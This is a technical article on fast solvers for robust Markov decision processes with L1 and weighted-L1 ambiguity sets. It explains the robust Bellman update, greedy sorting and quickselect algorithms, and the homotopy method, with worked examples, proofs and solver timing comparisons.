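# Fast solvers for robust Markov decision processes with L1 and weighted-norm ambiguity sets

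## Robust decision processes and why one update is expensive

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the system is in one of finitely many states, a decision maker picks an action, and the system moves randomly to a next state and yields a reward. Operations researchers use the model for inventories, hospitals and energy systems, and it is also the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. The transition probabilities usually come from limited data or a simplified theory, so they are wrong to some degree, and a policy that does very well in the estimated model can do badly in the real system.

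A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the single estimate of the transition probabilities with a set of probabilities around it. The task is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst member of that set. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1970s, and much more since the mid-2000s. Computation is a large obstacle. Solving an ordinary MDP means repeating one quick calculation many times. In a robust MDP, that calculation includes an optimisation problem for every state, which general-purpose solvers handle too slowly for anything beyond small models. Special-purpose algorithms remove most of this computation for one popular family of sets, those that limit the sum of absolute changes in probability (the L1 norm).

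### The ordinary model

A Markov decision process with S states and A actions has, for each state s and action a, a vector p(s,a) of the probabilities of moving to each of the S states and a vector r(s,a) of the corresponding rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, always picks the same action in a given state. A randomised policy draws the action from a probability distribution.

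The value function v of a policy has one entry per state, the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. To find the best achievable value function, one starts from any guess and repeats the Bellman update:

```
v(s) ← maxₐ p(s,a)ᵀ z(s,a)      where z(s,a) = r(s,a) + γv
```

The vector z has one entry per successor state, equal to the reward for moving to that state plus the state's discounted value. The update computes the expected value of z for each action and keeps the largest. This takes about S operations for one state and action, SA for one state, and S²A for a sweep over all states. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that there is always a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

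One example is small enough to work out by hand. It has a start state, a good state G with reward 1 and a bad state B with reward 0, and the system always returns to the start from G and B. The action matters only in the start state, where it sets the probability g of moving to G rather than B. The value of the start state is γg/(1 − γ²), which is about 2.37 when γ = 0.9 and g = 0.5.

### The worst case

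The robust problem puts a minimisation inside the maximisation:

```
max over policies π   min over p in 𝒫   p₀ᵀ v(π,p)
```

Here p₀ is the distribution of the starting state, v(π,p) is the value function of policy π under transition probabilities p, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of transition probabilities against which the policy must be robust. The set is centred on the nominal model p̄, the estimate from data. Researchers conventionally describe the minimisation as the move of a second player, "nature", who knows the policy and picks the probabilities that are worst for it, though the real system need not be hostile.

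For an arbitrary set, this problem is intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the inner minimisation is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed, a result cited in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026). (NP-hard means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.) Optimal policies may also have to randomise and depend on the whole history. The problem remains strongly NP-hard even if the set is convex, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

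The difficulty comes from paths with more than one transition. In Grand-Clément's second example, a reward lies two transitions away, so the value of the start state contains the product p·p′ of two transition probabilities. Longer paths give longer products, so the return is generally not a convex function of the probabilities. If nature can choose p and p′ independently, the problem can still be solved backwards, by first making the second state as bad as possible and then choosing p given that state's value. But if a single limit on total error covers both states, the damage from shifting p depends on how much of the limit is left for p′, and vice versa, so the problem no longer splits into one small problem per state.

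Rectangularity assumes that nature chooses each state's transition probabilities from a separate set, independently of its choices in other states, so the problem splits by state. Ho and colleagues report a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and others that the two kinds of rectangularity below are essentially the only structures that allow this split without further restrictions on the rewards.

### One budget per action, or one per state

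Both kinds use the weighted L1 norm, which multiplies each absolute change in probability by a positive weight for its successor state and adds up the results:

```
‖x‖ = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ|

sa-rectangular:   ‖p(s,a) − p̄(s,a)‖ ≤ κ(s,a)        for every state s and action a
s-rectangular:    Σₐ ‖p(s,a) − p̄(s,a)‖ ≤ κ(s)       for every state s
```

In both cases each p(s,a) must be a probability distribution, and the weights may differ between state-action pairs. The radius κ, or budget, limits how far the worst-case model can be from the nominal model. Each state-action pair has its own budget in an sa-rectangular set, while all the actions in a state share one budget in an s-rectangular set.

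With separate budgets, nature can choose the worst case for each action without weakening its choices for the others, which is equivalent to choosing after it sees the action. With a shared budget, nature must divide the budget among the actions knowing only the state and the policy, before the decision maker draws an action.

This order of moves determines whether randomising can help. The response function q(ξ) of an action is the worst expected value of z that nature can reach for that action with budget ξ. If each action has its own budget κ, a policy that picks action a with probability d(a) earns the weighted average of the actions' values q(κ), which never exceeds the largest of them. The decision maker may therefore as well always take the best action. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that an optimal deterministic stationary policy always exists in this case, and *Robust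 Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) also states that randomising does not improve the worst case. With a shared budget, nature divides κ among the actions in response to the probabilities d. The worst-case value is then a minimum of linear functions of d, so it is concave and can have its maximum in the interior, where the policy mixes actions.

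To illustrate this with the three-state example, suppose the start state has two actions, each with nominal probability 0.5 of reaching G and 0.5 of reaching B. All weights are 1, and only the start state is uncertain. To move probability δ from G to B, nature changes two entries by δ each, which uses 2δ of its budget. A budget of ξ on one action therefore lowers that action's probability of reaching G to 0.5 − ξ/2.

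If each action has its own budget of 0.4, either action reaches G with probability 0.3, as does any mixture of the two, and the start state is worth about 1.42. If the two actions instead share a budget of 0.4, nature uses all of it on the action a deterministic policy chooses, and the probability is again 0.3. But if the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, each unit of budget takes effect only half the time. The probability of reaching G is then 0.4 however nature divides the budget, and the start state is worth about 1.89. Any other mixture does worse, because nature would use the whole budget on the more likely action.

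Some problems with a shared budget can be solved optimally without a randomised policy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general result: stationary randomised policies always suffice for s-rectangular sets, but deterministic ones do not always suffice. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy can be awkward to use, because it is hard to explain to a doctor why a patient's treatment depended partly on a random number generator.

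*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) says that separate budgets give nature too much power and often lead to overly conservative policies, and that shared budgets partly fix this. The gain comes from setting the shared budget well below the sum of the separate ones. If it equals the sum, the s-rectangular set contains the whole sa-rectangular set, so its worst case is at least as bad. In the example, a shared budget of 0.8 brings the coin-tosser back to 0.3. The paper's inventory experiments, where a state can have hundreds of actions, used a budget of 0.2 for each action in the sa-rectangular version and 1.0 for each state in the s-rectangular version.

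### Repeating the robust update

With rectangular sets the worst-case problem has a Bellman equation of its own, and the robust Bellman update takes the place of the ordinary one:

```
sa-rectangular:   v(s) ← maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s,a)   pᵀ z(s,a)
s-rectangular:    v(s) ← max over d   min over p in 𝒫(s)   Σₐ d(a) p(a)ᵀ z(s,a)
```

Holding the policy fixed and keeping only the minimisation gives the robust policy update, which evaluates that policy in its worst case.

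Either update is a contraction with factor γ. If two value functions differ by at most ε in every state, the entries of z differ by at most γε, and so does the expected value of z under any probability vector, because the vector's entries add up to 1. Taking the minimum over a fixed set, and then the maximum outside it, cannot increase this difference, so the updated value functions also differ by at most γε. The update therefore has exactly one fixed point, the optimal robust value function v*, and robust value iteration, which applies the update repeatedly, converges to v* from any start. If the last update changed no state's value by more than c, the value function before that update was within c/(1 − γ) of v*.

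The convergence rate is the same as for an ordinary model, and it is slow when the discount factor is near 1. At γ = 0.995, the value Ho and colleagues (2020) used in their experiments, cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 1,380 sweeps. This hardly matters in the ordinary model, where a sweep takes little computation. In the robust model, every sweep contains S or SA minimisations, which can still take too much computation for practical use, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes.

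Safe policy improvement is an important reason to solve large robust models. Suppose a hospital has a fixed batch of records from the years in which it followed its existing rule, the baseline policy, and cannot try out alternatives on patients. It wants a new policy that it can trust to do no worse. Suppose also that the records support an ambiguity set that contains the true transition probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, with the budget set by a statistical bound on the estimation error. A policy's robust return is its minimum return over this set, so it is a lower bound on the policy's true return with the same confidence. If the new policy's lower bound is above the baseline's true return, the hospital can switch. If no policy meets this condition, it keeps the baseline. Comparing the two policies' worst cases is not enough, because the baseline's true return may be far above its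 worst case.

### The linear program inside the update

For one state and action, the minimisation in the robust update is a linear program, that is, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The absolute values in the norm are the only obstacle, and the usual remedy is an extra variable l for each successor state that bounds the change in its probability from above:

```
minimise     zᵀp              over vectors p and l with S entries each
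subject to   p − p̄ ≤ l,   p̄ − p ≤ l,   p ≥ 0
             Σᵢ pᵢ = 1,    Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ ≤ κ
```

The linear program has 2S variables and 3S + 2 constraints. If each action has its own budget, we solve the program once per action and take the largest optimal value.

A shared budget needs more work, because the update then has a maximum over d outside the minimum over p, and the two multiply each other in the objective. Linear programming duality gets round this. Every feasible, bounded minimisation problem of this kind has a partner, its dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Ho and colleagues swap the inner minimisation for its dual, so that two maximisations stand next to each other, and merge them into one. In a slightly condensed form, the program for one state is:

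```
maximise     Σₐ ( yₐ + p̄ₐᵀhₐ ) − κλ
subject to   yₐ + hₐᵢ ≤ dₐ zₐᵢ,    −λwₐᵢ ≤ hₐᵢ ≤ λwₐᵢ     for every action a and successor i
             Σₐ dₐ = 1,    d ≥ 0,    λ ≥ 0
```

The variable d holds the policy's action probabilities, and at the optimum λ is the rate at which the objective falls as nature's budget grows. In the coin-tossing example, with z equal to 1 for G and 0 for B, the optimum is d = (0.5, 0.5) with λ = 0.25, and the objective is 0.4, as before. The program now covers all actions at once and has about SA variables.

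For generic solvers, Ho and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of order S^4.5 for the first program and (SA)^4.5 for the second. The ordinary update needs S and SA operations, respectively. With 1,000 states, S^4.5 is about 3 × 10¹³, compared with 1,000 operations for the ordinary update. Solvers usually do much better than the worst case, however. In the 2026 paper, Ho and colleagues give the practical complexity of interior-point methods, a standard family of such solvers, as order A³S³, which is about what one would expect for a program with SA variables.

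Measured times are milder still, and bad enough. In 2020 Ho and colleagues timed Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 200 sweeps of the robust update, on a desktop processor with all its threads in use. One test problem was inventory management, where the number of possible orders grows with the size of the store and most successor states are possible. The other was balancing a pole on a cart, which has two actions and few possible successors per state. With unweighted norms they got these times, in seconds:

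| Problem | States | Budget per action | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | 14 | 25 |
| Inventory | 500 | 583 | 1,716 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | 23 | 23 |

Going from 100 to 500 inventory states multiplies the number of state-action pairs by about 25, since the number of actions grows with the number of states. Gurobi's time for separate budgets rose by a factor of 42, so the average program took less than twice as long. If the time per program grew as S^4.5, each one would have taken about 1,400 times as long. Much of the running time therefore comes from the number of programs, which is up to 94,000 per sweep at 500 states. Going from 500 to 1,000 states multiplies the number of programs by four, but the time had grown by at least a factor of 17 when the researchers stopped the run at 10,000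 seconds. With weighted norms, the 1,000-state runs finished in 4,071 seconds for separate budgets and 3,752 seconds for shared ones.

Two hundred sweeps are also far too few to reach a solution. Value iteration needs about 1,380 to reduce the error a thousandfold. For the 500-state inventory model, that many sweeps would take Gurobi over an hour with separate budgets and more than three hours with a shared one. An ordinary sweep of the same model needs at most 47 million multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. The cart-pole times show that a model with more than 500 states, which is a small number, can be manageable if it has few actions and sparse transitions, but a planner with many options in every state has neither few actions nor sparse transitions.

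These programs are all nearly the same problem. Each has one budget and one nominal distribution, and solving it means moving probability from successors with high z to successors with low z. A generic solver doesn't use this structure because it treats each program as an arbitrary set of inequalities. When all the weights are equal, sorting the entries of z is enough to solve the problem.

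## Sorting for the unweighted L1 ball

For one state and one action, setting every weight to 1 makes the ambiguity set the L1 ball Σᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ κ around the nominal model. Probabilities add up to 1, so if some successor states (receivers) gain probability, others (donors) must lose it. As in the coin-tossing example, moving probability δ between any two states uses 2δ of the budget κ, so nature can move at most κ/2 in total.

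Since every move has the same price, nature should pick the moves that do the most damage. It takes probability from the successors with the highest z and gives all of it to the one with the lowest:

```
1. sort the successors so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_S
2. p ← p̄;   m ← min( κ/2, 1 − p̄₁ );   p₁ ← p₁ + m
3. i ← S
4. while m > 0:
       t ← min( m, pᵢ )
       pᵢ ← pᵢ − t;   m ← m − t;   i ← i − 1
5. return p and pᵀz
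```

The cap of 1 − p̄₁ in step 2 matters only for large budgets, where the receiver's probability would otherwise exceed 1. The variable t is worth keeping in an implementation because it stores the minimum before the donor's entry changes. The pseudo-code in *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) omits t and computes the minimum twice, the second time from the entry it has just reduced. If followed literally, it empties a donor and then subtracts nothing from m.

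*Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an example with four successors, z = (4, 3, 2, 1) and p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The nominal expected value is 2.6. With a budget of 0.7, nature can move a probability mass of 0.35. It moves all of this to the successor with z = 1, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45. It takes all 0.2 from the successor with z = 4 and the remaining 0.15 from the one with z = 3. The worst distribution is (0, 0.15, 0.4, 0.45), and its expected value is 1.7.

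### Why the greedy choice is optimal

The proof is an exchange argument. It turns any distribution p within the budget into the algorithm's output through small changes, none of which raises the expected value or exceeds the budget.

First, suppose that some state i other than state 1 has gained probability η compared with p̄. Moving that η to state 1 changes the expected value by −η(zᵢ − z₁), which is at most zero. The deviation of entry i shrinks by η and that of entry 1 grows by at most η, so the L1 distance between p and p̄ does not increase. After we do this for every such state, only state 1 has gained probability.

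Next, suppose that state j has lost probability while state k, which has a higher z, still has some left. We can move an amount η from k back to j while keeping both entries at or below their nominal values. This leaves the distance from p̄ unchanged and lowers the expected value by η(z_k − z_j). After finitely many such swaps, the donors are emptied from the highest z downwards, with at most one of them only partly emptied.

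Finally, if some budget is left and another state still has probability, we can move more of that probability to state 1. This cannot raise the expected value, because z₁ is the lowest entry. The result is the algorithm's output, or a distribution with the same value if some entries of z are equal. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses the same kind of argument for the mirror-image problem of maximizing the expected value.

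### What an update costs

Sorting S numbers takes on the order of S log S comparisons. The loop handles one successor per pass, so the rest of the algorithm takes at most about S steps. The total running time is therefore quasi-linear, on the order of S log S. For 1,000 successors, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, about ten times the number of multiplications in an ordinary update.

The logarithmic factor from sorting can often be avoided. If the reward does not depend on the successor state, the entries of z have the same order as those of v for every state and action, so one sort at the start of a sweep is enough. Each state-action pair then takes about S steps and the whole sweep about S²A, which matches a non-robust model up to a constant factor. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) point this out for their best-case version of the problem in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement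 Learning*. If rewards do depend on the successor state, each pair needs its own sort.

Sparse models take even less computation, because only a state with positive nominal probability can be a donor. Strehl and Littman's program sorts only the successors that have occurred in the data, and it finds the receiver in a queue that covers the whole model. The receiver can be any state, including one with zero nominal probability. With a budget of 0.1, nature can therefore send the system to the worst state in the model with probability 0.05. A modeller who knows that such a jump is impossible has to exclude that state from the ambiguity set explicitly.

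A single update also doesn't need a full sort. Let λ be the dual variable on the budget constraint. Moving one unit of probability from state i to state 1 lowers the expected value by zᵢ − z₁ and uses two units of budget, so it is worth doing only if zᵢ − z₁ is greater than 2λ. The worst case therefore takes all the probability from states with z above a threshold, some of the probability at the threshold, and none from states below it. Petrik and Subramanian use this dual view to prove that quickselect, a selection algorithm, can replace the sort and reduce the running time to order S. Quickselect picks a random successor, splits the others into those with higher and lower z, and adds up the nominal probability of the higher group. If the sum is more than the amount to be moved, the threshold is in the higher group. Otherwise, the algorithm empties that group and continues searching among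 the rest. The list shrinks by a constant fraction per round on average, so the expected running time is proportional to S.

Petrik and Subramanian compared their algorithm with CPLEX, a commercial linear-programming solver, on problems with 10 to 10,000 variables, and found it several orders of magnitude faster. They also timed a full value function update in a model of an inverted pendulum with 1,600 states and three actions. The ordinary update took 8.7 milliseconds, and the robust one took 9.7 with a budget of 1 and 8.8 with a budget of 2, where nature can put all the weight on the worst outcome. The overhead of 11 per cent or less is small, but nature had only about nine outcomes to choose from in each state, so there was little to sort. The comparison with CPLEX is better evidence for large problems.

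The paper merges similar states to make a large model smaller. Its L1 ball is slightly unusual because it constrains the weights of the original states within each merged state, which nature chooses. The linear program has the same form as the one for transition probabilities, so the algorithm applies unchanged.

### The response function

Since the algorithm empties donors in a fixed order, it is easy to follow the worst case as the budget grows. In the four-state example, the successor with z = 1 is always the receiver:

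| Budget ξ | Donor | Slope of q(ξ) | Probabilities at the end of the range | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.6 |
| 0 to 0.4 | z = 4 | −1.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 2.0 |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | z = 3 | −1.0 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6) | 1.4 |
| 1.0 to 1.8 | z = 2 | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| above 1.8 | none | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |

Each slope is half the difference between the receiver's z and the donor's, because a unit of budget moves half a unit of probability. The response function q is therefore piecewise linear. It has at most S pieces, one for each possible donor and a flat one at the end, where the receiver has all the probability.

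The function is also convex, because the donors come in order of falling z and each one lowers the value by less per unit of budget than the one before. In the example, the first 0.4 of budget lowers the value by 0.6, while the last 0.4 before the flat part lowers it by only 0.2. Convexity can also be proved without this ordering. If we average the worst distributions for two budgets, the triangle inequality ensures that the result is within the average of the two budgets, and its expected value is the average of the two values. The worst case for that budget can be no higher. This argument holds for any norm, including a weighted one.

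After the sort, running totals give every breakpoint of q in another S steps, so computing the entire function takes about as long as computing one of its values. Quickselect finds only a single point of q. That is enough for the update when each action has its own budget, but when several actions share one, nature has to compare the effect of an extra unit of budget on each action, so the entire function is useful.

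The algorithm also produces the worst distribution, which some faster alternatives to value iteration require. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier specialised methods computed only the optimal value, but Petrik and Subramanian's pseudo-code outputs the distribution.

### Intervals, and best cases for exploration

Filling states in order of value is older than its use with L1 balls. In 2000, Givan, Leach and Dean used it with interval sets, which bound each transition probability separately from below and above. In the worst case, nature gives every successor its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability in order of increasing z, filling each successor to its upper bound before moving to the next. If each probability in the four-state example can vary by 0.1 either way, this gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2), with an expected value of 2.2. The total change is 0.4, but an L1 ball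 of radius 0.4 allows a worse value of 2.0, because nature can concentrate the whole change on the most damaging pair of states.

For L1 balls, Ho and colleagues trace quasi-linear robust updates to Iyengar's 2005 paper and to Petrik and Subramanian. Between those two papers, reinforcement learning researchers used the same routine for nearly the opposite purpose, to choose which actions to try when the transition probabilities are initially unknown. Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation puts an L1 ball around the observed frequencies for each state-action pair and plans with the most favourable distribution in it. The ball is wide for a pair with few observations, so a rarely tried action looks attractive until the data show otherwise, whereas a robust planner with the same balls would avoid it.

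The same algorithm gives the best case when −z replaces z. The successor with the highest z gains up to κ/2 in probability, taken from the successors with the lowest z. With a budget of 0.4, the four-state example gives the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and a value of 3.1, compared with 2.6 for the nominal model and 2.0 in the worst case.

Speed matters here because the learner must replan repeatedly as data arrive. Strehl and Littman also analysed a variant that drops the optimisation and instead adds to each action's value a bonus proportional to 1/√n after n trials. They suspected that this variant would learn slightly more slowly but need less computation, and left open which method was better in practice.

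Jaksch and colleagues credit the routine to Strehl and Littman and use it in UCRL2, an algorithm that maximises average reward without discounting. UCRL2 replans only when the number of trials of some state-action pair has doubled. Without a discount factor, the contraction argument no longer guarantees that value iteration converges, and a policy that cycles through the states with a fixed period could prevent convergence. The routine happens to rule out such policies because, in each sweep, it gives the same top-valued state a positive probability from every state, including itself.

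With high probability, UCRL2's total reward over T steps falls short of an optimal policy's by at most order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where D measures how long it takes to travel between states. One factor of √S in this bound comes from the radius of the L1 ball, which has to grow with the number of states to contain the true distribution. For fixed-horizon problems, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses a different optimistic form of value iteration and proves a bound that grows only as √S when T is large enough.

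### Where the argument needs equal weights

The exchange argument relies on all moves having the same price. With a weighted norm, moving probability δ from state i to state j uses (wᵢ + wⱼ)δ of the budget, so the damage per unit of budget is

```
(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (wᵢ + wⱼ)
```

Suppose the successor with z = 1 in the four-state example has weight 3 and the others keep weight 1. Moving probability from the successor with z = 4 to the one with z = 1 lowers the expected value by 3/4 per unit of budget, while moving it to the one with z = 2 lowers the value by 2/2 = 1. With a budget of 0.4, the first move lowers the value to 2.3 and the second to 2.2, although the second receiver has a higher z.

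The first step of the proof fails here because giving the probability to the lowest state would exceed the budget. The second step can fail in the same way if the donor with the higher z also has the higher weight. Ho and colleagues showed in 2018 that a state can be ruled out as a receiver if another state has a lower z and a weight that is no higher. This leaves only the state with the lowest z when the weights are equal, but several candidates can remain when they are unequal, and the best pair of donor and receiver then depends on both z and w.

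## The homotopy method for weighted L1 balls

Ho and colleagues introduced a homotopy method in 2018 (journal version 2021) to find the best pairs of donor and receiver when the weights differ. A homotopy method starts from a version of the problem with an obvious solution and tracks how the solution changes as a parameter moves to the value of interest. Statisticians use a similar method, LARS, to fit the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) for all penalty sizes at once.

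The homotopy parameter is the budget ξ. At ξ = 0, the ambiguity set contains only the nominal distribution p̄, so the worst-case value is p̄ᵀz, as in an ordinary update. The method then traces the worst-case distribution as ξ increases to κ. This takes little computation because only two probabilities change at a time, regardless of the number of successor states.

### Why only two probabilities change at a time

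The worst distribution solves the linear program from the first section, which has a probability pᵢ and a bound lᵢ for each successor, or 2S variables in total. As long as a larger budget would allow a worse distribution, nature uses the whole budget, so the budget constraint holds with equality, Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ = ξ.

A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. In 2S dimensions, a corner is a point that 2S independent constraints determine by holding with equality. Two of these "active" constraints can be the equations Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ = ξ. At least 2S − 2 must come from the inequalities, and each successor has three:

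```
pᵢ − p̄ᵢ ≤ lᵢ        p̄ᵢ − pᵢ ≤ lᵢ        pᵢ ≥ 0
```

The three inequalities contain only two variables, pᵢ and lᵢ, so at most two of them can count towards the total. If two do, they fix pᵢ at p̄ᵢ when the first two inequalities are active, and at zero when the last one and either of the others are active. A successor whose probability varies with the budget therefore contributes at most one active constraint.

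If every successor contributed two active constraints, the total would be 2S. The corner needs at least 2S − 2, so at most two successors can contribute fewer than two. Because the probabilities sum to 1, one cannot change alone, so two change, a donor's and a receiver's, by the same amount in opposite directions. Both change at a constant rate while the same constraints stay active, so q(ξ) is piecewise linear.

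### The slopes

Let i be the receiver and j the donor. In an ordinary pair, the receiver is at or above its nominal probability and the donor is at or below its own. Moving a small amount δ from j to i then uses (wᵢ + wⱼ)δ of the budget, as in the previous section, and changes the expected value by (zᵢ − zⱼ)δ, so the slope of q is

```
ordinary pair:    (zᵢ − zⱼ) / (wᵢ + wⱼ)
```

With unequal weights, the donor can also be above its nominal probability, because it was a receiver earlier. Call this a surplus pair. Both deviations are now upwards. The other successors stay where they are, so the budget equation is

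```
wᵢ (pᵢ − p̄ᵢ) + wⱼ (pⱼ − p̄ⱼ) + constant = ξ
```

Taking δ from j brings it closer to its nominal probability, which frees wⱼδ of the budget. Adding δ to i uses wᵢδ. The net price is the difference, so

```
surplus pair:     (zᵢ − zⱼ) / (wᵢ − wⱼ)
```

A surplus pair needs wᵢ > wⱼ. If wᵢ ≤ wⱼ, the transfer would lower the value without using any budget, so nature should have sent the probability to i in the first place. For the same two successors, the surplus slope is steeper than the ordinary one because its denominator is smaller. Nature therefore moves a successor's surplus before taking any of that successor's nominal probability.

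The two changing probabilities cannot both be below their nominal values, because the others would be at their nominal values or at zero, and the total would be less than 1.

In the 2018 paper, the formulas for the two changing probabilities have the wrong sign in the surplus case, although the slope is right. Ho and colleagues give the correct signs in the 2021 version.

### Following the path

The method lists all slopes that lower the value, sorts them, and works through the list once:

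```
1. p ← p̄;   ξ ← 0;   q ← p̄ᵀz
2. for every pair with zᵢ < zⱼ, put into a list:
       (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(wᵢ + wⱼ)      as an ordinary pair
       (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(wᵢ − wⱼ)      as a surplus pair, if wᵢ > wⱼ
3. sort the list, steepest slope first
4. for each entry in the list:
       ordinary:  if pᵢ ≥ p̄ᵢ and 0 < pⱼ ≤ p̄ⱼ,  δ ← pⱼ        else skip
       surplus:   if pᵢ ≥ p̄ᵢ and pⱼ > p̄ⱼ,      δ ← pⱼ − p̄ⱼ   else skip
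       pᵢ ← pᵢ + δ;   pⱼ ← pⱼ − δ
       q ← q + δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)
       ξ ← ξ + δ(wᵢ + wⱼ)  or  ξ + δ(wᵢ − wⱼ)
       record the breakpoint (ξ, q)
5. q stays constant for larger budgets
```

An ordinary pair stops when the donor's probability reaches zero, and a surplus pair stops when the donor's probability returns to its nominal value. Each step changes two entries of p and takes constant time. If every action has its own budget, only q(κ) matters, so the program can stop within the step that reaches κ. If actions share a budget, the program has to run to the end.

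One pass through the list is enough because q is convex. Its slope only gets flatter as the budget grows, so the path never returns to a slope that the method has already passed. To prove correctness, first note that the recorded function cannot lie below q, because every recorded point belongs to a distribution within the budget. Suppose it lies above q somewhere, and consider the last budget before the two separate. From there q falls more steeply than the recorded line, so some admissible pair must have a steeper slope than the one the method used. This contradicts the rule that the method always takes the steepest admissible pair.

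### An example with unequal weights

Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with four successors, z = (2.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0), p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and w = (1, 1, 2, 2). The nominal value is 1.30. Successor 4 is the worst outcome, but sending probability there is expensive. The list has nine slopes:

| Slope | Donor → receiver | Kind | Probability moved | Budget so far | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
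| −2.9 | 1 → 4 | surplus | none: 1 has no surplus | 0 | 1.30 |
| −1.4 | 1 → 3 | surplus | none: 1 has no surplus | 0 | 1.30 |
| −1.0 | 1 → 2 | ordinary | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| −0.967 | 1 → 4 | ordinary | none: 1 is empty | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| −0.9 | 2 → 4 | surplus | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| −0.467 | 1 → 3 | ordinary | none: 1 is empty | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| −0.375 | 3 → 4 | ordinary | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| −0.3 | 2 → 4 | ordinary | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
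| −0.2 | 3 → 2 | ordinary | none: 3 is empty | 2.7 | 0 |

Only four of the nine entries move any probability. The worst distribution goes from p̄ to (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then to (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0, 0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0, 0, 0, 1). For a budget between two breakpoints, the method stops partway through a step. At κ = 0.5, half of successor 2's surplus has moved to successor 4, which gives (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a value of 0.81.

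Successor 2 is a receiver at first and then a donor twice. The 0.2 that leaves successor 1 goes through successor 2 on its way to successor 4. Sending it directly would reach the same distribution at the same budget of 0.6, but the detour does more damage at every budget in between. At 0.4, the direct route gives a value of about 0.913, compared with 0.90. A program without surplus pairs would get stuck after the first step. Its next move would be from 3 to 4, and at a budget of 0.6 it would report 0.825 instead of 0.72, so it would overestimate the worst case. (The 2018 paper lists only the first three donor-receiver pairs for this example. The 2021 version has all four.)

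The proof assumes that the slopes are all different. In the same example, if z₂ were 29/30 instead of 0.9, three entries would have the same slope: 1 → 2, 1 → 4 and the surplus pair 2 → 4. If the sort put 2 → 4 first, the program would skip it because successor 2 has no surplus yet. It might then move everything from 1 to 2 and never return to 2 → 4 to use the surplus this creates. Changing z very slightly removes any tie and has a correspondingly small effect on q. The program of Ho and colleagues instead queues pairs whose slopes are within a small tolerance of the current one and repeatedly checks whether they have become admissible.

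Some ties are harmless. The unweighted example with z = (4, 3, 2, 1) has several ties because its neighbouring entries all differ by 1, but whenever a tied pair has the wrong receiver, its donor is already empty by the time the method reaches it.

### Removing dominated receivers

With S successors, there are about S²/2 ordinary pairs and at most as many surplus pairs. Sorting them all takes on the order of S² log S operations. Ho and colleagues found in tests that this naive version was about as fast as a commercial linear-programming solver, and in 2018 they added that it was sometimes slower. The method's advantage therefore depends on shortening the list of pairs.

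The rule for excluding receivers removes dominated successors. Successor i is dominated if another successor has a z and a weight that are both no higher than i's, and at least one of them is lower. If nature sent probability to a dominated i, redirecting it to the better successor would free wᵢ of the budget per unit, because i is above its nominal probability, and would use at most wᵢ per unit. The expected value would not rise, and either it or the budget use would strictly fall. A path that sends probability to i is therefore never optimal. If two successors have the same z and the same weight, the program needs to keep only one of them as a possible receiver.

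To find the remaining receivers, we sort the successors by increasing z, with ties in order of weight, and keep each one whose weight is lower than every weight kept so far. This takes on the order of S log S operations. In the example, the sorted order is 4, 2, 3, 1, with weights 2, 1, 2, 1, so only successors 4 and 2 remain. This removes the slopes −1.4 and −0.467. We can also remove the slope −2.9, because a surplus donor must have been a receiver before and successor 1 never is.

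The rule does not apply to ordinary donors. Any successor with positive nominal probability can still lose probability, so the shortened list has up to S entries for each remaining receiver.

### When the method is quasi-linear

Among successors with the same weight, only the one with the lowest z can be a receiver. If the weights take C different values, at most C receivers remain, the list has on the order of CS entries, and the method takes

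```
order  CS log(CS)
```

operations for one state and action. The response function has at most about CS pieces. With equal weights, C = 1, and both the receiver and the S log S cost are those of the sorting algorithm. With a handful of weight classes, the cost is still nearly proportional to S.

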